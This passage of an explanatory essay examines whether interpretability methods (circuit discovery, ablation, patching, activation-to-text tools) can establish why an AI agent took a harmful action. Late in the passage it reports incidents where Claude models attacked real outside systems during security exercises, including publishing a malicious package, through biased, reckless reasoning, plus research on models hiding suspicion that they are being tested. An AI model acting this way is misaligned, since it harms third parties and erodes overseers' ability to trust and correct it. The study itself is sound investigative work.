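Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and six attribute an action to the early layers while four attribute it to the late ones. The fraction of pairs of analysts who agree is $(6\times5+4\times3)/(10\times9)=42/90$. The flip rate is the fraction of pairs who disagree, 24 of 45, or about 0.53. The modal share, $\pi^*$, is the proportion of analysts who made the most common claim, here 0.6.

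Mahale proposes that a claim should count as "filable" at a tolerance of $\alpha$ only if

$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of the ten analysts would have to agree, so the six-to-four split fails. An eight-to-two split would pass, even though more than a third of the pairs of analysts would still disagree. To apply the criterion, a regulator needs to know how many defensible analyses lead to the same claim, but doesn't have to decide which analyst is right.

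For GPT-2 small, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. With nine possible claims, the maximum was about 89%. The most common claim, a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, had a share of 41.1%, far below the 80% that even the loosest tolerance required. The second most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, had 28.5%. The two experts in the photograph case could therefore both have followed accepted practice.

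Standardising the analysis reduced the disagreement, but much of it remained. The choice of how to measure whether a circuit works mattered most, and when Mahale held it fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Under the strictest control, which removed all mention of size from the claim and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which part of the network was responsible. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same claim, so all of this remaining disagreement came from smaller circuits, which are also the ones a person would have some chance of understanding.

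These percentages describe Mahale's grid of options, not a survey of real experts. One of the four success measures rejected almost no analyses, so it supplied 52% of those that survived and strongly influenced which claim was most common. Under the strictest control, randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often than the discovered ones, in 38% of pairs. Circuit discovery therefore does find something out about the model, but in this test it did not find enough for two analysts to rely on each other's conclusions.

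### Different circuits that do the same work

The median pair of Mahale's circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Makou and colleagues argue that such differences can come from the search for circuits rather than from different mechanisms. They studied five openly available language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D" and some other words, "A B C" should lead to "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from less common to very common, and added a mixed condition. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model, 75 in all.

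In the largest model, a typical pair of circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections, while two circuits from the same band shared 39%. So merely repeating the extraction with fresh examples from one band produced most of the difference seen between bands.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The added connections helped with words from other bands 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own, depending on the model, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own band. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed practically as well as a full circuit. The researchers also replaced the model's activations on a sequence from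 one band with those from another, and in the four larger models the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

A method that never detects different mechanisms would give the same results, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. Separate tests on six of these networks confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. This time, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

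Mahale tested whether the disagreeing circuits might all do the same thing by checking which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits matched on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The two studies may conflict less than this suggests. The least accurate of Mahale's circuits were right only about half the time, whereas those of Makou and colleagues kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Two inaccurate circuits can easily fail on different examples. Makou and colleagues report that their circuits matched on 78 to 93% of examples in the four larger models. But these circuits were right roughly 88 to 96% of the time, so they would match on about 79 to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. By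 Mahale's measure, the circuits that Makou and colleagues consider equivalent might therefore look unrelated too.

Errors may be a poor guide to mechanism. A circuit is the model with most of its connections neutralised, so its errors could depend on the missing connections rather than on how the remaining ones work. The better evidence from Makou and colleagues is that connections and activations found under one condition also work under another, and Mahale's study has no equivalent test. If Makou and colleagues are right, the two experts might have found different pieces of one mechanism, and their statements to the court about early and late layers would then reflect their software settings more than the model.

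A more troublesome possibility is that the model has several complete routes to the same output. Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but do not prove it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports almost non-overlapping circuits that perform equally well on their own, on the same task that Mahale used, and treats this redundancy as a feature of the model's normal operation. Others have described backup components that take over only when an experimenter damages the main ones. If several routes normally run side by side and each is enough to produce the output, the output is overdetermined, and no single route passes the but-for test.

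These findings come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Mahale studied one task on one small model released in 2019, and as of August 2026 had planned but not run a repeat on a Pythia model. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of processor time for 75 circuits in models with at most 1.4 billion weights. The tasks, such as choosing a name or copying a word, are also much simpler than deciding to delete a folder after dozens of tool calls. Mahale thinks it isn't obvious whether the flip rate would rise or fall in a larger model, which would have more components on which circuits could differ. Both studies define a circuit by connections between whole components, and Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features, like the one that led from Dallas through Texas to Austin, are equally ambiguous.

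### From a task to a single case

Most circuits describe how a model performs a task on average over many examples, but an investigator has to explain one action. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may handle different examples of the same task in different ways. A circuit found on one version of a task can fail on another, and a circuit found on a mixture of versions can combine two mechanisms and still score well. The paper proposes grouping examples by how similar the model's computation is, then looking for one circuit per group. In the garden furniture shop's case, a circuit for "refunds for late parcels" might combine refunds that depended on a lost parcel with refunds that depended on the word "late", and so give the wrong explanation for the refund being investigated.

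*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines answers to single questions in language models from three families. For each answer, it takes the group of neurons that an ordinary demonstration would report as responsible and tests every subset. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The shop's agent gave the refund a probability of only 0.34, so if this pattern carries over to agents, an investigator should expect the refund to have several internal explanations. A decision with a probability of 0.99 would be more likely to have only one.

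### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

One way to choose between rival circuits is to prefer the smallest, which is $v_1$ in the six-component network. The smallest circuit is hard to find in a real network because there are so many candidates. Mahale's version of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so the number of possible circuits has almost 10,000 digits.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case without the time required growing explosively with the size of the network. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output on just one input is already this hard, and requiring it to work on all inputs is harder still. The problem remains intractable in networks with fewer layers, or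 when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Counting the circuits that reproduce the output is also hard, so an investigator who has found one has no known efficient, general way to learn how many others there are.

Popular search methods take a shortcut by deleting one component at a time and keeping each deletion that barely changes the output. In the six-component network, such a search deletes $v_6$, which always outputs 0, and then stops, because deleting any one of the other five changes the output. It reports a circuit of five components when one would have been enough. In larger networks, the order of deletions can also affect which of several workable circuits the search finds. This helps explain why repeated searches find different circuits.

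Adolfi and colleagues also identified problems that an investigator can solve efficiently. One is finding a working circuit and at least one component that it cannot do without. If components are removed in a fixed order, the output starts right with all of them in place and ends wrong with all of them gone, so some single removal must break it. The investigator can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million components. This establishes that the component is a but-for cause only within that circuit, which may still contain many irrelevant components.

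An investigator can also test whether the components in a small suspected group act as backups for one another. Ten components have only 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all. This would reveal overdetermination within the group, but not a backup elsewhere in the network.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and they apply to a simple type of network that is also part of every transformer. Trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it.

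Hadad and colleagues found that stronger guarantees take much more computing time. They tested small image classifiers with software that can prove statements about a network over a whole continuous range of inputs. On one standard set of photographs, the usual method found a circuit in about a quarter of a second, but only 46.5% of its circuits stayed faithful under every small change to the image. The version with proofs took about 50 minutes, and all its circuits stayed faithful, although they were only slightly larger. Verification software is still too limited for leading models. Even a proof that a circuit is faithful and contains nothing superfluous wouldn't show that it is the only one, since all five circuits in the miniature network meet that standard.

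### Whether a true explanation would fit in a person's head

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a complete explanation would be much use even if researchers found it. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model instead.

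Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a summary keeps the main patterns but loses the rare cases, where many of the risks are. They cite a months-long study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers found components that seemed to carry out a task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of individual molecules. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related position, that faithful explanations grow with the systems they explain until they are useless to us.

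This is a good argument against explaining an entire model in a paragraph, but an investigator usually has to explain only what the model did with one text. That explanation is smaller, though perhaps not small enough. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 parts to explain one word of a small model's output.

A better reply is that an explanation only has to be accurate at the level of the question. The developer's engineer wants to know whether the refund depended on a representation of a lost parcel or on a direct link from the word "late". A correct answer could fit in one sentence and leave out nearly everything else the network did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a standard of explanatory faithfulness that investigators could in principle use to check how much a short account misses, instead of arguing about whether it is too simple.

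Rare cases still matter because a harmful action is often one itself, so a summary of what the model usually does may not explain the action under investigation. An explanation of this refund doesn't have to cover other unusual situations, but if it doesn't, the shop can't rely on it to predict what the model will do in the next one.

Explanations can also disagree on simpler questions. Mahale also produced statements for people affected by a decision, based on which part of the input mattered. The simplest version allowed only two answers, and 39.5% of pairs still disagreed. However, an investigator can find out which part of the input mattered without a circuit, by editing the input and resampling.

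The engineer's question is different, because both routes could respond to the same changes in the text. She could answer it without finding the one true circuit, by collecting the circuits that pass testing and checking whether they all include a representation of a lost parcel. If they do, it makes no difference which one she picks. If only some of them do, the refund may have had both causes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Austin" seemed to.

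## Does altering a component show that it caused the action?

Suppose the engineer investigating the refund finds a component that seems to represent a lost parcel. She removes it and reruns the model on the same text. The component may have played a part in the refund even if the refund is as probable as before, and it may not be the cause even if the probability falls sharply.

### When either of two components is enough

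In a hypothetical network, components A and B each add 3 to the score for an action, and the network takes the action whenever the score is above 2. Both are active, so the score is 6. Removing either one leaves a score of 3, so the network still takes the action. Removing both leaves 0, and the action stops. By the but-for test, neither A nor B caused the action, although nothing else in the network favoured it.

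The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Roughly, it lets an investigator apply the but-for test under altered circumstances. If B were off, the action would depend on A, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the rule stricter. For $X=x$ to be a cause of an outcome $\varphi$, both must have happened, and there must be an alternative value $x'$ and a set of other variables $W$ such that

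$$[\,X\leftarrow x',\; W\leftarrow w\,]\;\neg\varphi$$

where $w$ is the value that $W$ actually had. In words, the outcome disappears if we change $X$ while freezing some other things as they really were. No smaller part of $X$ may pass the same test. Since B was actually on, the investigator can't switch it off to make A look decisive. The cause is A and B together, and each is only part of a cause.

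Freezing helps when one cause stops another from operating, which philosophers call preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose gender settles a credit decision before anyone checks her credit. If the lender turns her down and the check would have led to the same result, her gender fails the but-for test. But if we freeze the fact that no check took place and change her gender, she is no longer refused, so her gender was a cause.

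Other methods divide the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, hold that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Their measure is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that voter. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group, averages what each member adds:

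$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $v(S)$ is 1 if the action happens with only the components in $S$ active, and 0 otherwise. A contributes 1 if we switch it on first, because it produces the action, and 0 if we switch it on second. Its average contribution is one half, and so is B's.

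The methods differ again if we raise the threshold from 2 to 4, so that the action needs both components:

| Method | Either is enough (threshold 2) | It takes both (threshold 4) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 definitions | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Only the pair is a cause | Each is a cause |
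| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

An engineer who wants to prevent the action has to disable both components in the first situation but only one in the second, and she could not tell from the Shapley values which situation she was in. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, only that it is useful.

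### Causes that a search can miss

Most searches of a network change one component at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such searches will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller also argues that networks probably contain many redundant causes, since developers can often delete or compress much of a network with little loss of performance. For example, one neuron might respond to geography and another to politics, and both might promote the names of countries. If either neuron is enough to activate a later component almost fully, removing only one will barely change the answer.

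Measuring the score instead of the action only partly solves this. In the example above, removing A lowers the score from 6 to 3, which is easy to see. But when a later component's output has levelled off, removing an earlier component hardly changes the score. Researchers also usually count a component as a cause only if its effect exceeds a cutoff. Mueller adds that missing a few causes matters if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, because searches would then keep missing the same kinds.

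He recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as removing them where they are active. In the example, switching on A alone would produce the action and show that A is sufficient. He concedes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when he wrote. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable influence.

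In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the two kinds of test in GPT-2 small, using the same task as Mahale, choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Copying one attention head's normal activations into a run on a sentence with different names raised the score for the right name by 2.575, more than for any other head. Replacing the same head's activations in the normal run lowered the score by only 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth, so the network barely depended on it even though it could have a large effect by itself.

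Restoring components one at a time can also miss important ones. Some heads detect that a name appears twice and pass this on to other heads. Restoring one of these heads has almost no effect in a run where the receiving heads lack information they need, so this test missed heads that removal ranked highly. The rankings from restoration and removal nearly matched when the sentences differed by a single word, but in GPT-2 medium, on the same naming task, their correlation was only 0.15.

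### Later layers that make up for the loss

A component can also look unimportant because other parts of the network compensate when it is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion weights 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late layers of neurons that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of its lost contribution.

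When one component is altered, others can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested single attention heads in a smaller model on a million tokens of ordinary text and found incomplete self-repair for many of the later heads. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component that had the effect in the intact network is responsible, or the ones that compensate for it, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causes might help answer this.

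*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to applying Halpern's definition. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help produce the right name. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. The researchers then removed the three heads while holding the backup heads they had identified at their original outputs. The margin fell sharply, revealing an effect that removal alone had hidden. Halpern's definition does the same thing in Alice's case.

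In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. When they weakened this signal in steps, most of the compensating components responded in proportion, whereas dormant components should have done nothing until the signal fell to some critical level. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 52 were what they call counterweights, which push against the main signal even in the undamaged model and push less as that signal weakens.

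Suppose one component adds 4 to a score and a second subtracts half of whatever the first adds. Removing the first lowers the score by only 2, because the second then subtracts nothing. The first therefore looks half as strong as it is, even though no other component has taken over its work.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements suggest that each description fits some heads. One documented backup lowered the score for the right name by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after they removed the main heads, which looks like a counterweight. Another raised the score by 0.05 before the removal and by 0.31 after it, which is closer to a dormant backup. Three more had about the same effect in both conditions. This matters for blame because a component that makes the refund more likely only after the engineer has damaged the network may have made it less likely on the original run.

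### Values the network never produces

To remove a component, an experimenter has to replace its value with another, commonly zero, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for a true statement and 8 for the false version. Setting it to zero changes it by 10 rather than 2, and may give it a value it never has in normal use. A large effect might then show only that the rest of the network works poorly when it receives unusual values.

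Ahmad and colleagues put all these choices on one scale. If $v$ is the inserted value, $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values for the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value for the opposite statement minus its actual value, then the dose is

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 replaces it with the opposite. Setting the neuron above to zero gives a dose of $2(9-0)/(-2)=-9$. Inserting the average usually gives an overall dose close to 0, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs of statements that the neuron barely distinguishes. Two studies that both report "removing" a component may therefore have done different things to it.

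Even an average activation can be unnatural. Mueller repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which two neurons' joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a combination that never occurs.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Activation patching copies values from a real run, which makes it seem safer. But researchers often patch only one direction in activation space, which mixes values from two runs. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden neurons in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

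The first neuron copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output with a weight of 2 but is always 0. The third copies the input and passes it on with a weight of 1, so it alone produces the output. With an input of 1, the neurons' values are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are 5, 0 and 5, and the output is 5.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the sum of the first two neurons from the run on 5. The patch raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each neuron, so the first becomes 3 and the second becomes 2. The output is then $2\times2+1=5$, the same as if the experimenter had patched the third neuron. The sum appears to carry the input to the output, but only because the patch activated the second neuron, which is zero on every real input.

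The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one misleading direction in a layer of neurons reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. Comparing the two effects is therefore a useful check, though a discrepancy is only a reason to suspect an illusion, not proof of one. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful, and *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than patching everything at its location.

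### Editing a fact where tracing did not find it

Researchers sometimes support a claim about where a network stores something by editing the weights there and showing that the output changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they scrambled the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that brought back the right answer presumably carried the fact. The researchers also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

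Tracing barely helped predict which edits would succeed, though it should have if editing works best where the fact is stored. At layer 6, where the editing method is normally applied, edits succeeded 99% of the time on average, even for facts that tracing had located elsewhere. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. In other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation.

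Hase and colleagues think tracing can show where information is carried, but not where an engineer can best change it. A change to one layer can apparently override what several others contribute. Mueller suggests that undetected redundant causes might explain part of the mismatch. An engineer who stops the refunds by editing a layer has found a place where she can control them, but the original refund may have come from somewhere else.

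### Findings that survive random weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output, often using gradients. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, were largely insensitive to the weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map from another method after several blocks of layers were given random weights. The map still looks convincing because the outline of the bird in the photograph is visible.

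*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the original test depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it. The researchers built images with several objects and trained networks to classify only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful, but a map that would look the same for an untrained network is poor evidence about a trained one.

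In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent activity in its brain. They had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this result to plausible findings in neural networks with random weights. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which automatic scoring of feature descriptions gave high marks even to random structure. If an engineer tests 10,000 irrelevant components of a large language model and accepts any result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 tests, she should expect about ten false discoveries.

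### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can test a particular finding by comparing it with the effect of removing random neurons, whereas random weights test the method. In an example published by Goodfire, the model Qwen3-32B had to name who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character, which was Scar. Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba", the main character, and cut the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

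In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), the engineer Ömer Tekin Yavuz asks how much such a demonstration proves. He used groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

Yavuz's first experiment used questions about capital cities and a small Qwen model. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the preference on reworded and entirely new questions. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.12. The preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris. Someone who had only set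 them to zero would probably have concluded that they caused the answer "Paris".

The second experiment used riddles like the *Lion King* one in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into the run on the full riddle. This switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did. In those 28 cases, the smallest subset of the 12 that worked had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked alone.

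Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model modestly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. He also searched only within the 12 neurons he had selected.

These alternatives look similar to overdetermination but differ from it. Changing either subset removes the original answer, so both pass the but-for test, whereas neither component passed it in the two-component network. Many small changes can alter a model's answer when it is close to switching, and each of them identifies a but-for cause. A component that did contribute may still fail the test when the model is far from switching, because the rest of the network supports the answer enough without it.

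### Stronger tests and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to use several replacement values. For the refund, the engineer could give the suspected components the values they had in conversations about parcels that arrived on time, and do the same to random groups of equal size. This takes only a few more runs per group and would have exposed the problem with the capital-city neurons. She should also report how close the model was to taking a different action.

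Testing whether a component is sufficient, as well as necessary, roughly doubles the work. Searching for backups adds about the same amount of work again. Gong and colleagues measure each remaining component's effect before and after removing the main ones, and rank the components by how much their effect grows. For GPT-2 small's 141 other heads, this takes 284 evaluations of the model on the test sentences. A real backup ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But an investigator has to know the main components already, and when the researchers removed the wrong three heads, the ranking was no better than chance.

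Testing every subset of components gives the most complete answer but quickly becomes impossible as the number of components grows. The 18 neurons in Goodfire's example have 262,144 subsets, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2\times10^{43}$. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore try random subsets during training and also search for the most damaging one. Random sampling can catch common failures but miss one that only a rare combination causes.

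The choice of test texts matters too. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal in the test data, only one of which affects the output. An explanation that names the wrong input can still pass the intervention tests. The engineer could make the same mistake if every late parcel in her examples came with an angry message. She would discover it only if she thought to include calm complaints about late parcels.

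Joshi and colleagues warn that an average effect over many prompts doesn't show what would have happened on any one of them, and they consider most claims about single prompts hard to verify. *Representation in large language models* (2025) is more optimistic, because researchers can rerun the same input as often as they like. Even so, the engineer could not rule out a backup she never looked for. If altering a component made no difference, that component might still have been one of two that were each enough to cause the action.

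## Can internal readings show what a model knew or intended?

The engineer investigating the refund could try to read the agent's components instead of altering them. If the agent's activations indicated that the parcel was on its way, the remark in its chain of thought about a lost parcel would look like an excuse. Researchers now have tools that turn activations into words. Anthropic made the most thorough attempt to use them after real harm in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems.

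All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. An internal research model got into a third party's system after its own target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic studied these three in depth and looked only briefly at the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It also released the record of the Mythos 5 incident so others could check its conclusions, and agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access for an independent investigation.

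### From honest mistake to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, and the company concluded that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic abandoned that explanation and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now blamed the incidents on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

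Part of the evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the record, and asking whether it pointed to a real or simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

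This gap overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, and they had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, an instruction that gives good reason to doubt that a website is real. The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating all that time.

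The figure later jumped back to about 40%, just after the software compressed the older part of the record. This suggests Mythos 5's confidence depended partly on how much of its earlier reasoning it was still reading.

### Edits that changed its words but not its actions

The investigators used resampling to test whether Mythos 5's stated belief affected its actions. They returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, and let it continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

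Telling Mythos 5 outright that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica, had a much larger effect. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Perhaps it recognized a real chance of harm and continued as long as it had any doubt that the target was real. That would be reckless, but it wouldn't require hidden certainty. The amount of doubt it needed to continue must also have varied, because in the AI Security Institute's test it kept attacking despite repeated evidence that the developer was a real person.

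Mythos 5 also seems to have continued partly because of its own previous turns. When the investigators inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last in the text, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed. Without a reminder it never stopped. The instruction was still in the text in every case, so the information available to the model can't explain the difference.

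Edits gave a clearer answer for Opus 4.7, which had openly called its target a real website. Adding a registration record for an established business reduced the share of runs in which it took some action against the target only from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and most of the remaining action was harmless reading of pages. A more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently knew that the company was real and assumed that it had permission, a conclusion Anthropic reached without reading the model's activations.

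### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic also wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it did not write down. One tool it used was the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone.

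Training rewards the pair for bringing the reconstructed activation $\hat h$ close to the original $h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the descriptions contained no useful information, the reconstructor's best guess would be the average, which scores 0. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the autoencoders for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

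This score does not depend on whether the text is true or even readable English. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language. Researchers can also edit a description, reconstruct an activation from both the original and the edited version, and add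 the difference to the model's activations. When they changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model changed its line about half the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a destructive-coding test, although the model never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the figure, as expected if the descriptions track suspicion. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if even one description mentioned a test, so the percentages are not probabilities that the model believed it was being tested. In a blackmail scenario, this method detected suspicion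 less often than the model openly expressed it, and descriptions of tokens right next to the model's own remarks about a test did not mention one. Finding no signs of suspicion in the activations is therefore only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

The main weakness is that the descriptions include invented details, a problem called confabulation. One description of a couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. False details usually fit the general subject, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers learned this by checking claims about the text the model had read, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what it was thinking.

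### How the template lens works

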